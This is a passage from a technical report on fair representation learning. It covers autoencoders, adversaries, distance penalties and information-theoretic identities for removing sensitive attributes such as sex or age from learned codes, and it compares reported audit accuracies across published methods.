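LAFTR's code leaks less about age than the others, but its audit accuracy is still about 2 points above guessing, compared with nearly 5 points for the ordinary network. Some leakage is compatible with equalized odds because an adversary that receives the label penalizes only what the code reveals about age beyond the label, and the label is itself related to age.

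The two rows for the output-only adversary come closest to a test of the decoder. Adding reconstruction changed the audit accuracy from 78.6 to 78.7 percent, but this does not show that reconstruction is harmless. The output-only adversary never receives the code, so it removed almost nothing. Even without reconstruction, the code leaked about as much as the ordinary network's, which left little for a decoder to add. The table also gives a single figure for each model, so a difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance. The comparison does show that the maximum mean discrepancy can fall by a factor of about 30 while an audit classifier predicts age just as well. The informative comparison would be LAFTR with and without reconstruction, which the table does not include.

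### Sweeping the weights

Most designers choose the loss weights by trial and error. They train models with many different weights, plot each model's leakage against its error, and keep the models that no other model beats on both. These form the frontier, from which a user can choose.

Even a fine sweep can miss much of the frontier. Take the groups with averages of −4 and +4 again, and suppose that training always finds the lowest loss. When the removal weight is less than about 21 times the reconstruction weight, the best shift is almost zero and the audit accuracy is above 99.99 percent. Just above that ratio, the best shift jumps to 3.6 and the accuracy drops to 66 percent. No ratio gives an accuracy in between, although a shift of 2.5 would give 93 percent. The gap occurs because moving two distant groups closer together hides very little at first, while the reconstruction error rises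 from the start.

Knobbout criticizes fixed weights because nobody knows in advance how a given weight will affect leakage, no weight guarantees a certain level of removal, and a company would find it hard to justify the weight to the people concerned. A limit on leakage is easier to explain. Knobbout's example is a rule that even a very good adversary must not identify gender from a loan application with more than 60 percent accuracy.

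### Limits with learned multipliers

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, turned such a limit into a training method. Their goal is to

maximize I(X;Z | S) subject to I(Z;S) < ε

"Learning Controllable Fair Representations" maximizes the information that the code carries about the record beyond what the sensitive attribute S already reveals, while keeping the code's leakage about S below a limit ε. The paper shows that the methods of Zemel, Edwards, Louizos, Madras and their colleagues approximate this problem with fixed multipliers, which weight the penalties relative to reconstruction. With a fixed multiplier, ε has no effect on the solution, so the designer has to try different multipliers until the leakage is low enough.

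Song and colleagues let training adjust the multiplier λ. In simplified form, their loss is

reconstruction error + λ · (estimated leakage − ε)

Training updates the encoder and decoder to lower this loss, and updates λ to raise it. λ grows while the leakage is above the limit, which gives removal more weight, and shrinks when the leakage is below it, though never below zero. The full method also uses a second multiplier to limit the total information in the code.

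An adversary estimates the leakage, so the limit is only as reliable as the adversary. A weak adversary underestimates the leakage, so λ stops growing too early.

Song and colleagues tested learned multipliers on the Adult data, on credit records of 1,000 people in Germany, and on Heritage Health with 18 groups formed from age and gender. At each of four leakage limits, a single run with learned multipliers produced a code with more information about the record than the best of 25 fixed-weight models, and took about as long as training one of them. In another test, they imposed limits for three definitions of fairness at once. Reaching those limits by repeatedly doubling fixed weights took 12 times as much computation as learning the multipliers.

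They also varied the number of steps the adversary takes for each encoder step. This clearly affected how much of the allowed leakage the codes used, although they concluded that the result is not very sensitive to the number of steps. Going from one adversary step to ten lowered the measured leakage from 0.10 to 0.06 on Adult, where the limit was 0.10, and raised it from 0.17 to 0.28 on Heritage Health, where the limit was 0.30. All of these codes met their limits.

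Learned multipliers do not always find the solutions that a sweep over λ misses. Song and colleagues prove that learned multipliers lead to the constrained optimum if the encoder and decoder can be any probability distributions. Real networks are more restricted, and the encoder in the line example can adjust only one number. No value of λ makes a shift of 2.5 the best choice there, so training would not settle on that shift at any λ.

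*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) develops this approach further. It trains a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, under an explicit limit on unfairness. After every gradient step, its program updates the adversary and then checks the limit again. The experiments on Adult used limits from 0.04 to 0.16.

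### Keeping the encoder and adversary in step

Knobbout's own remedy for unstable training replaces Edwards and Storkey's thresholds with a gradual adjustment called dampening:

d = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

Here g is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group in the batch. If the groups are equal and the adversary is right 80 percent of the time, d is 0.6. When d is near zero, the encoder trains almost like an ordinary autoencoder while the adversary learns. When d is near one, the adversary almost stops learning while the encoder learns to remove the group information.

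Knobbout combines this with stacking, an idea from earlier work. The method trains an encoder for a period, freezes it, and trains a new one on its output, repeating these steps until an adversary's accuracy is below the chosen limit. A later encoder cannot restore information that a frozen one has removed, because of the data processing inequality.

The experiments used plain decoders and two artificial sensitive attributes. One was whether a film review was positive, for 25,000 reviews that a language model had converted into 512 numbers each. The other was whether a handwritten digit was an 8. The table gives the accuracy of a neural network as audit classifier, with the variation over ten runs:

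| Training method | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 81% | 99% |
| Edwards and Storkey's method | 69% ± 12 | 95% ± 1 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 61% ± 4 | 98% ± 1 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53% ± 3 | 93% ± 2 |
| Guessing | 50% | 90% |

The three stacked encoders also had a lower reconstruction error than Edwards and Storkey's method. Better training improved both removal and reconstruction, so poor optimization caused part of the apparent conflict in the older results. Some conflict remained, because each additional encoder reduced leakage but raised the reconstruction error. Dampening alone was not enough on the digits, where a single encoder leaked more than the older method did.

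In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019), Roy and Boddeti train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is highest when all groups are equally probable. An encoder trained to lower the probability the adversary assigns to the correct group gains most by making the adversary confidently wrong, but the adversary can then become correct just by swapping its answers. The entropy-based removal term also doesn't require the true value of S.

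With an ideal adversary, maximizing its entropy is the same as maximizing its log-loss, because the average entropy of correct probabilities equals their log-loss. The difference matters while the adversary is still adapting to the encoder. Roy and Boddeti show this with an encoder, a predictor and an adversary that have one parameter each. When the predictor's parameter is zero, the ordinary game circles around its solution without reaching it, while the maximum-entropy version converges.

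On the German credit data, an audit classifier identified gender with 72.7 percent accuracy after maximum-entropy training and 80.2 percent after ordinary adversarial training. Credit predictions were also more accurate after maximum-entropy training, at 86.3 percent compared with 74.4 percent. On Adult, the audit accuracies were much closer, at 65.5 and 67.7 percent, and always answering "man" does about as well. These experiments had no decoder, so it is an open question whether maximum-entropy training helps when a reconstruction loss rewards keeping the information it tries to remove.

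### Distance penalties and conflicting gradients

A distance between the groups' codes avoids the moving target, since it has no adversary to train. Researchers still use this older kind of penalty. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, needed an estimate of law students' ability that was independent of race. One of their methods compresses each record into a single number with a variational autoencoder and this loss:

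squared reconstruction error + 0.5 · (distance of the code from a normal distribution) + 10 · MMD

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' codes. Generali Lince and colleagues compared this autoencoder with an otherwise identical one without the MMD term. They used each code to adjust a predictor so that people with the same estimated ability would get the same distribution of predictions in every group. With the code trained without the MMD term, the adjustment reduced the squared distance between the groups' predictions to 72 percent of its original value and raised the prediction error by 0.3 percent. With the penalized code, it reduced the distance to 1 percent of its original value and raised the error by 2.7 percent.

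Predictions worsened much more on a dataset about crime in US communities. There the squared distance fell to 15 percent with the ordinary code and 0.1 percent with the penalized one, but prediction error rose by 11 and 32 percent, respectively. The same weight of 10 therefore gave nearly complete equality on both datasets but increased prediction error by very different amounts. These errors come from a later prediction, so they do not measure how much reconstruction worsened.

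Measuring the angle between the gradients of two loss terms in the encoder shows a conflict more directly. The cosine of this angle is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) measured it in image models that combined reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which typically draws the codes of matching inputs together and pushes others apart. The cosine was negative in 86.3 percent of training steps. The gradients also differed in size and the loss surface was strongly curved, which together tend to prevent training from converging. The negative cosines show that reconstruction can oppose another goal through most of training, but the 86.3 percent figure does not carry over to fair representations because a contrastive loss is not a removal penalty.

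*Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) proposes reconciling conflicting gradients from prediction and fairness losses at every step before combining them. It treats all the losses symmetrically, without explicit weights. A similar rule for reconstruction and removal would help where some change to the encoder improves both. The line example has no such change, because the two gradients are exactly opposed at every shift between no removal and complete removal. Treating them symmetrically there implicitly chooses weights.

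## Does the conflict end if the decoder is told the sensitive attribute?

A plain decoder can rebuild records better when the code leaks the sensitive attribute S. A conditional decoder receives S as a separate input, so the code can leave S out without making the rebuilt records any worse, which in theory ends the conflict. In practice, trained codes usually still leak S unless the loss also includes a removal penalty. The conflict also returns if the rebuilt records must themselves hide S, or if S is unknown at decoding time.

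Suppose that a record consists of two independent fair coins, X = (S, N). The table gives the leakage of four codes and the number of bits about X that each decoder is missing:

| Code | Leakage | Missing with a plain decoder | Missing with a conditional decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| N alone | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| N, turned over whenever S = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
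| A constant | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

With the plain decoder, leakage and missing bits add up to at least one in every row, as the inequality for plain decoders requires. The conditional decoder rebuilds the record perfectly from N, which leaks nothing. But it does just as well with both coins, which leak everything, so a conditional decoder allows the sensitive attribute to be removed, but minimizing reconstruction error doesn't require it.

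A removal penalty with any positive weight breaks this tie, because removing S does not increase the reconstruction error here. In the example of two groups on a line, the encoder can send Z = X − s, which gives both groups the same distribution, and the decoder can add s back. Audit accuracy is then 50 percent and the reconstruction error is zero, whereas the same code with a plain decoder had an error of half the total variance.

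The third row of the table shows that independence from S does not guarantee that a code is informative on its own. The turned-over coin is independent of S, and anyone who knows S can recover N from it, but a buyer who has only the code learns nothing about N.

### A code that always exists

These examples are instances of the functional representation lemma, which El Gamal and Kim state in their textbook *Network Information Theory*. For any S and X, there is a variable Z that is independent of S and that, together with S, determines X exactly. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) notes that such a Z exists for any variables with values in Polish spaces, which include the real numbers and real vectors, so the lemma also covers continuous data. If S and X have finitely many possible values, Z needs at most |S|·(|X| − 1) + 1 values, according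 to *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025). That paper also extends the lemma to codes that may leak a chosen amount ε, which it constructs by adding a randomized response to the independent code.

Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, strengthened the lemma. They prove that one can choose Z so that

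H(X|Z) ≤ I(X;S) + log₂(I(X;S) + 1) + 4

H(X|Z) is the number of bits about X that a decoder lacks when it has the code but not S. For a code that leaks nothing, H(X|Z) is at least I(X;S). The strong lemma therefore guarantees a code that lets a conditional decoder recover X exactly and is also close to the best possible for a plain decoder. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2026) shows that when I = I(X;S) is large, the worst-case H(X|Z) is I + log₂ I plus a constant of about 0.08 bits and terms that vanish as I grows.

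With two groups, the stronger bound adds nothing. Once Z is known, only S is still uncertain, so at most one bit of uncertainty remains. The bound matters for attributes with very many values, such as a person's identity.

### Matching people by rank

A small case shows what the lemma's code looks like. Let X be 1 if a customer owns a home, and suppose that half of the women and three quarters of the men do. The code is a number between 0 and 1. The decoder has a threshold for each group: a woman is an owner if Z is below 0.5, and a man is an owner if Z is below 0.75. The encoder draws Z at random from the range that leads to the right answer:

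| Customer | Range of Z |
|---|---|
| Woman who owns a home | 0 to 0.5 |
| Woman who does not | 0.5 to 1 |
| Man who owns a home | 0 to 0.75 |
| Man who does not | 0.75 to 1 |

Among women, half of the codes fall evenly between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1. Among men, three quarters fall evenly below 0.75 and one quarter above it. Z is therefore uniform in both groups and carries no information about sex, yet the decoder recovers every record. Only three ranges matter (below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75), so a code with three values would be enough, which is the limit the lemma gives for this case.

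The encoder needs both the randomness and the customer's sex. Without randomness, it could only divide the women into two halves and the men into three quarters and one quarter. No labelling can make those shares match, so the only code independent of sex would be a constant. If the encoder adds noise but does not receive the customer's sex, it treats all owners alike. More of the men are owners, so the two sexes can have the same distribution of codes only if owners and non-owners do too, in which case the code contains no information about X.

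The code also means something different from the column it replaces. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 belong to women who do not own a home and to men who do. If the groups are equal in size, a buyer with only the code can predict home ownership with 87.5 percent accuracy. The lemma also allows less useful codes. If the decoder instead treats men as owners when Z is above 0.25, the code is still independent of sex and reconstruction is still perfect, but the buyer's accuracy falls to 62.5 percent, the same as guessing that everyone owns a home.

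For a continuous column such as income, the corresponding code is a person's rank within their group, and no noise is needed. A woman who earns more than 70 percent of women gets the same code as a man who earns more than 70 percent of men. This is attractive if the income gap reflects discrimination that the bank should not repeat, but less so if the bank wants to know whether a customer can afford a monthly payment, which depends on income rather than rank.

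*On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) uses the lemma to design codes with perfect demographic parity for a known task. Its randomized encoder may use the record, the sensitive attribute S and the outcome Y. If the limit on irrelevant information in the code is loose enough, the code and S together determine Y completely. For a user without S, one guarantee is that the code carries at least H(Y) − H(S) bits about Y, where H is the entropy, the number of bits needed to describe a variable. This guarantee also requires a loose limit, but on the code's total information about the record. In the most common setting, with a yes-or-no outcome and two equal groups, H(Y) − H(S) is zero or negative, so the guarantee is empty.

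### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

The lemma proves that a suitable code exists but gives no method for a neural network to learn it from examples. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (Louizos et al., 2015) addresses this with a model of how records are generated. The model draws S, independently draws Z from a standard normal distribution, and passes both to the decoder, which returns a distribution over records. This independence assumption is the factorized prior, p(s)·p(z).

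The encoder receives the record and S and returns a normal distribution over codes, q(Z|X,S). In its simplest version, training minimizes

−log p(X|Z,S) + KL( q(Z|X,S) ‖ p(Z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as a person's distribution over codes moves away from the standard normal. Minimising this term therefore moves the codes of both groups towards the same distribution.

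If the model fitted the data perfectly, telling the decoder the sensitive attribute would be enough to make Z independent of it. Averaging the model's exact distribution of Z over all the records in a group would then give the prior p(Z), which is the same for every group. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the learned codes inherit the model's independence given infinite data and an encoder that matches the model's exact distribution. Neither condition holds in practice. Encoders usually return normal distributions with independent coordinates, which may match the exact distribution poorly, and a flexible network can reduce the mismatch by introducing new correlations.

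Louizos and colleagues identify another way S can leak into the code. Their full model also trains a classifier to predict Y from the code, and if Y is correlated with S, a code that predicts Y well tends to reveal S, whatever the prior assumes. To remove this information, they penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' codes. With more than two groups, the penalty compares each group's codes with those of the whole population. They also sample the code from the encoder's distribution instead of using its mean, because they found that the extra noise helps remove S.

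### Results on personal records

On the Adult census data, the 2013 clustering method predicted income more accurately than the autoencoder and had the smallest gap in decisions. But a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could still find S in the clustering method's codes, and Louizos and colleagues judged their own model best at removing S. The distance penalty reduced the autoencoder's gap in decisions considerably compared with the same model without it. On the Heritage Health data, both a linear classifier and a random forest could predict age from the codes of the model without the penalty. With the penalty, only the random forest did better than chance.

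*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) reports that gender can be predicted with 67.0 percent accuracy from the Variational Fair Autoencoder's representation of the Adult dataset, compared with 85.0 percent from the raw records. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.4 percent, so by these figures the removal is complete. Accuracy in predicting income falls only from 85.0 to 81.3 percent.

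A stronger audit gave a very different result. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of model and tested its codes with neural networks of increasing depth. The audit accuracy for gender was 88.2 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for guessing. They could reproduce the low leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The codes therefore hid gender from a weak audit classifier but not from a strong one. (The 2015 paper's text describes the sensitive attribute in Adult as age, but its plot of the codes labels men and women, and Moyer and colleagues also conclude that it was gender.)

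### Faces under five lights

The Extended Yale B dataset contains photographs of 38 people lit from different directions. The task is to recognize the person, and S is one of five lighting states. Lighting is independent of identity, so removing it need not hurt recognition. This makes the dataset a cleaner test than Adult, although it does not concern fairness. Louizos and colleagues followed the set-up of *Learning unbiased features* (2014), using 190 training pictures, one for each person in each lighting state.

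| Input to the classifiers | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, logistic regression | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.2% | 96.1% | 78% |
| Code of the Variational Fair Autoencoder | 43.5% | 56.5% | 84.6% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 3% |

The code leaks much less about the sensitive attribute than the original pictures do, but classifiers can still predict it from the code far better than chance. Logistic regression beats guessing by 76 points on the pictures and 36.5 points on the code, so it keeps almost half of its advantage. The random forest keeps just under a third.

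Other methods have removed more of the information about lighting. With a maximum-entropy adversary, Roy and Boddeti reduced the audit accuracy for lighting to 40 percent and recognized 89 percent of the people. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* reports 20 percent for lighting, which is chance, and 86 percent for identity. These results show that a code can identify people without revealing the lighting, but the methods do not train a decoder, so they do not show whether such a code would also allow good reconstruction.

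The rise in identity accuracy from 78 to 84.6 percent is weak evidence that removal itself improves recognition. The lower figure comes from logistic regression on the pixels, while the higher one comes from a trained network, so learning useful features may explain much of the gain. *Learning unbiased features* made a fairer comparison between networks of the same kind, trained with and without a distance penalty. Neither had a decoder, and the penalty raised identity accuracy from 72 to about 82 percent.

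Lopez and colleagues repeated the autoencoder experiment with and without the penalty. They also tested a related kernel penalty that uses the exact direction of the light instead of five states. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results were:

| Model | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, logistic regression | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 74% | 89% | 72% |
| Conditional, no penalty | 77% | 99% | 74% |
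| Conditional, with maximum mean discrepancy | 49% | 58% | 69% |
| Conditional, with the penalty on light direction | 48% | 71% | 75% |

The conditional model without a penalty leaked more than the plain autoencoder. A likely reason is that its encoder also receives the lighting state and can copy it into the code, while the plain encoder has to infer it from the picture. Removing lighting information reduced identity accuracy by five points with one penalty and left it unchanged with the other, so the effect on recognition depends on the method, even when lighting has nothing to do with identity.

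### Adding an adversary

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, combined a conditional decoder with an adversary that predicts S from the code Z. Their theoretical reason is that subtracting the mutual information between Z and S from a conditional variational autoencoder's training objective does not change the best achievable value, because an ideal code is already independent of S. The same subtraction would change that value with a plain decoder.

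Their experiments used the MNIST dataset of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, with the digit as S and a code of 20 numbers. The code should keep the handwriting style, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes, and the decoder should add the digit. Without an adversarial penalty, a classifier could identify the digit from the code with these accuracies:

| Networks that receive S | Accuracy for the digit |
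|---|---|
| Neither | 97.1% |
| Decoder only | 84.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 75.1% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Here, unlike in the experiment with faces, giving S to both networks reduced leakage. The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. For example, the face model also trained a heavily weighted classifier and had only 190 training pictures. In both cases, most of the sensitive information stayed in the code until the designers added a penalty.

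As Wang and colleagues increased the adversary's weight, its accuracy approached chance. The model's fit to the pictures changed only slightly with a conditional decoder but quickly became much worse with a plain one, which also needed larger adversary weights to reach a similar level of removal. This comparison is the most direct evidence that a conditional decoder eases the conflict in trained networks. Wang and colleagues also tried a heavier weight on the Kullback–Leibler term, which removes information of every kind from the code. This also removed sensitive information, but the model fitted the data less well and its pictures were blurrier.

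The accuracies near chance deserve some caution because Wang and colleagues measured leakage with a classifier trained alongside the autoencoder. In the models with a penalty, this classifier was the adversary itself. An encoder that has learned to hide the attribute from one classifier may not hide it from a new one. Moyer and colleagues found this problem in another adversarial method on Adult, where the adversary from training failed to predict gender but a classifier trained afterwards predicted it easily.

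### Fader Networks

In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) used the same combination to edit photographs of faces, for example by adding glasses or opening a mouth. The encoder receives only the picture, and the decoder receives the code and a list of attributes. After training, a user changes an attribute and decodes the same code again.

Telling the decoder the sensitive attribute works only if the decoder uses it. Lample and colleagues report that without a further constraint, the decoder learns to ignore the attributes it receives, and changing them has no effect. *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi Supervised Variational Auto Encoders* (2021) offers an explanation for models that also predict the attribute. The network can learn that prediction separately and reconstruct the picture from the code alone, so the decoder tends to ignore the attribute.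 A large code makes this easier. *Overcoming the Disentanglement vs Reconstruction Trade-off via Jacobian Supervision* describes a similar problem in a related design, where some numbers in the code stand for specified attributes. Enlarging the rest of the code improves reconstruction but lets the decoder ignore those attributes.

Lample and colleagues prevent this with an adversary that predicts the attributes from the code. Once the code no longer reveals whether someone wears glasses, the decoder has to use the attribute to rebuild the picture. The adversary's weight rises steadily from zero to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, so the system begins training as an ordinary autoencoder. The researchers call this schedule critical because without it the adversary disturbed the encoder too much, even at low weights.

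The choice of weight is still a compromise, since high weights produce blurry pictures and low weights produce poor edits. One reason may be that a yes-or-no attribute describes only part of what changes in the picture. To rebuild a particular pair of glasses, the decoder needs their shape and colour, and a code that stores these details only for people with glasses reveals who wears them. The lemma suggests avoiding this by giving everyone a code that would correspond to some pair of glasses. The edited pictures partly fit this idea, since the decoder added frames of different shapes and colours to different faces.

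Human raters judged pictures from the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs. They said whether each picture looked like a real photograph and, in a separate task, which value of the attribute it showed:

| Pictures | Looked real: mouth / smile / glasses | Attribute recognized: mouth / smile / glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93% / 87% / 89% | 89% / 88% / 98% |
| Rebuilt with the true attribute | 88% / 75% / 79% | 92% / 90% / 95% |
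| Rebuilt with the opposite attribute | 79% / 31% / 45% | 66% / 97% / 77% |

An older method scored only 10, 10 and 48 percent on the last measure, so the decoder clearly uses the attribute. But a third of the judgments about mouths did not match the requested change. The ratings are also only indirect evidence of removal, because Lample and colleagues did not report how well a newly trained classifier could predict the attributes from the code.

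### When the rebuilt record must hide the attribute

A conditional decoder solves the problem only if the credit bureau sells the code itself. The bureau may prefer to sell rebuilt records, which have readable columns. If the decoder receives each customer's true sex, the rebuilt records match the originals, including all their proxies for sex. Making the code independent of sex then offers no protection, because the decoder restores the information that the encoder removed.

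The bureau could instead decode everyone with the same value of S. The rebuilt records then depend only on Z, so they are independent of sex if Z is. But the decoder is then a plain one again, so the reconstruction error returns. In the home-ownership example, decoding everyone as a man turns a quarter of all women from non-owners into owners. That changes 12.5 percent of the records if the groups are equal in size. No other method can change fewer, because the ownership rates differ by 25 percentage points and the published rates must be equal.

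The error also depends on which common value of s the decoder is given. In the example of two groups on a line, decoding everyone as a member of the group with the higher average leaves that group's records unchanged and moves everyone else's by 2. The average squared error is then 2, equal to the total variance. Setting s to zero, halfway between the groups, reduces the error to 1, the same as for complete removal with a plain decoder, and divides the distortion equally between the groups.

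An imperfect decoder can also reveal the attribute through flaws in the pictures it edits. Suppose a service wants to hide who wears glasses by decoding every face without them. Faces that had no glasses are only reconstructed, while the others are edited. In the ratings for Fader Networks, people took 79 percent of reconstructions for real photographs but only 45 percent of edits, so a viewer could often suspect that a face had worn glasses because the picture looked artificial. The Fader Networks adversary receives only the code, so training does not penalize such traces. When Edwards and Storkey removed text from photographs, they avoided this gap by giving the adversary the rebuilt picture.

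### When the attribute is missing

A decoder without S is a plain decoder, so the reconstruction error returns. This may not matter if the bureau sells only codes, because it can discard the decoder after training. It matters if a bank needs to recover the original incomes, for example to check a disputed decision, but is not allowed to hold data on sex.

A bank that knows each customer's sex, S, can combine it with the code Z and the decoder to rebuild the full records, including everything the encoder removed. Its decisions can then differ between the groups by as much as if it had the original data, because demographic parity is guaranteed only for decisions based on Z alone.

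The attribute S may also be missing when the encoder processes new customers. Moyer and colleagues point out that S can be expensive to collect, impossible to obtain or legally inadvisable to share. Their method, which combines a conditional decoder with a penalty on the total information in the code, needs S only during training. Fader Networks and the version by Wang and colleagues that gives S only to the decoder also encode new pictures without S.

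How much this restriction harms reconstruction depends on the data. In the home-ownership example, an encoder that is not given a customer's sex can only produce a worthless code. The restriction does less harm in the example of two groups on a line, because the groups mirror each other. The code Z = |X|, the distance from zero, has the same distribution in both groups and can be computed without s. A decoder that receives s can usually infer which side of zero the record is on, and its squared error is about 0.27, or 13 percent of the total variance. An encoder with access to s could reduce that error to zero.

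The restriction may matter less for records with many columns, since the other columns often reveal the attribute. With the four hundred weak proxies from the start of this report, an encoder could infer a customer's sex with 98 percent accuracy and treat the two groups differently without receiving the sex column. But it would encode the other 2 percent of customers, whose records are least typical of their sex, as members of the wrong group.

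## Why does the code also have to be small?

A conditional decoder receives the sensitive attribute S directly, so any copy of S in the code is redundant, but minimizing reconstruction error alone does not remove that copy. A penalty on the rate, the number of bits the code carries about the record, discourages this redundancy. Training can then remove much of S without an adversary or a penalty on the distance between the groups' codes, but a tight limit on bits also removes details unrelated to S.

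### Leakage, rate and reconstruction

An identity connects these three quantities for every encoder that receives only the record X. *Fair Representations by Compression* derives it from the chain rule for mutual information: what Z reveals about two variables equals what it reveals about the first, plus what it reveals about the second given the first. Taking S first and rearranging gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;{X,S}) − I(Z;X | S)

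where the bar means "given". Taking X first gives

I(Z;{X,S}) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;S | X)

The last term is zero. The encoder receives only X, so for a given record the code depends on nothing else except random noise, and S cannot help to predict it. Therefore

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S)

The chain rule also gives I(X;{Z,S}) = I(X;S) + I(Z;X | S). Substituting this for the last term produces the identity:

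I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(X;{Z,S}) + I(X;S)

The left side is the leakage. The three terms on the right are the rate, the information about the record available to a conditional decoder, and a property of the data that no encoder can change. At a fixed rate, better conditional reconstruction therefore reduces leakage bit for bit. If reconstruction stays the same, each bit cut from the rate reduces leakage by one bit.

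For the record of two coins, X = (S, N), the fixed term I(X;S) is 1 bit:

| Code | Rate | Information in code and S together | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 |
| N alone | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

If the encoder also receives S, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the term I(Z;S | X) can be nonzero, and it is added to the right side. In the home-ownership example, the first three terms sum to 0.70 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.20 bits, and this term adds 0.20 bits, so the leakage is zero. The term can also include leakage that a penalty on I(Z;X) doesn't affect. Suppose the record reveals nothing about sex, but the encoder receives the customer's sex and copies it into the code. Leakage then rises by one bit while I(Z;X) stays the same.

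### The price of a bit

Suppose the designer minimizes the number of bits the conditional decoder is missing plus β times the rate. In the coin example, the loss is 2β for a code containing both coins, β for N alone and 1 for a constant. N alone has the lowest loss for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 it ties with the code containing both coins, which leaks everything. At β = 1 it ties with the constant, which carries no information and has the lowest loss for any larger β.

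*Fair Representations by Compression* arrives at the same range from an objective that penalizes leakage directly. It starts by maximizing I(X;{Z,S}) − γ·I(Z;S), then uses the identity to replace the leakage term. This gives a penalty of β = γ/(1+γ) per bit, which stays below 1 however large the leakage weight γ is.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, use the same identity to show that several published objectives belong to one family and differ in their weights on rate, conditional reconstruction and prediction of Y. Some members weight the rate more heavily than reconstruction, and by the coin calculation these need the prediction term to keep the code from becoming empty.

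Achille and Soatto proved a limit on how much irrelevant information a code can hold, and this limit falls as the code gets smaller. It does not cover S when the decoder is plain, because S then helps rebuild the input. A conditional decoder is given S, so the code only has to supply what S does not already explain, and compression can remove S.

### Few bits, not few numbers

A code with few numbers is not necessarily small in this sense. In the hundred-feature example, a linear autoencoder's one-number code was the sum of the features, which kept the whole leak. If the decoder is given S, the sum reconstructs the features only as well as any other direction does, because all directions vary equally within each group. The code may therefore still keep the sum.

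Penalizing the number of bits in the code does put leakage at a disadvantage. Suppose the encoder can send either the sum or a direction in which the groups agree, with the same small amount of noise. Both help a conditional decoder equally. The sum takes up to 0.49 bits more because its values are spread over two groups with different averages. By the identity, these extra bits are exactly its leakage.

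Twenty 32-bit numbers can store 640 bits, while 23 bits are enough to give each of eight million customers a separate code. Cerrato and colleagues prove that a deterministic network leaks as much as the original record if every layer maps different inputs to different outputs. This doesn't always hold for networks whose layers become narrower, although they apply it to those too. For example, deleting the sum of the hundred features is deterministic and makes the record narrower, but it hides the group completely. Still, with finitely many customers, almost any setting of the weights gives each distinct record its own code, so narrow layers alone do little to guarantee that information is removed.

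They then tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searches for the best audit classifier. Four of the methods, including the Variational Fair Autoencoder and one by Moyer and colleagues, produced noisy or coarsely rounded codes. At high removal weights, the audits of these codes did little better than guessing. The other four methods were deterministic and had no such rounding, and their audits did much better than guessing at many or all weights. One of the successful methods rounded its codes without adding noise, so randomness is not essential.

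That method is a variant of the one in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), which uses neurons that output random bits. Because each neuron has so few possible values, the designer can compute its leakage directly and use it to bound the leakage of the whole layer. All four successful methods also penalized leakage in some form, so the experiment suggests that limited precision makes removal possible, but not that limited precision is enough by itself.

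### An upper bound instead of an adversary

Moyer and colleagues turned the identity into a training loss. A real decoder's average negative log-likelihood is never lower than the number of bits an ideal decoder would be missing, so

leakage ≤ rate + conditional reconstruction error − H(X|S)

H(X|S) is the number of bits needed to describe a record given S. It depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. A poor decoder makes the bound too high but never too low.

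The rate is the average divergence between one customer's distribution of codes and the mixture of all customers' distributions. This mixture is hard to compute. Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average divergence between pairs of customers in the same training batch. For normal distributions, each of these divergences has a simple formula. If two customers' codes are single numbers with the same noise variance σ², it is

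(difference between their averages)² / (2σ²)

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A batch of 128 customers has 16,384 ordered pairs, which a computer can process quickly as matrices.

Apart from sampling error, the average over pairs is never lower than the true rate, but it can be much higher. For two equally common codes centred on −3 and +3 with a noise variance of 1, the true rate is about 1 bit, while the average over pairs is 9 nats, or 13 bits. The penalty therefore pushes distant codes together much harder than their information content warrants. A conference reviewer considered the reliance on normal distributions the biggest drawback of the paper by Moyer and colleagues.

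The complete loss adds this bound, with weight λ, to the loss of a conditional variational autoencoder:

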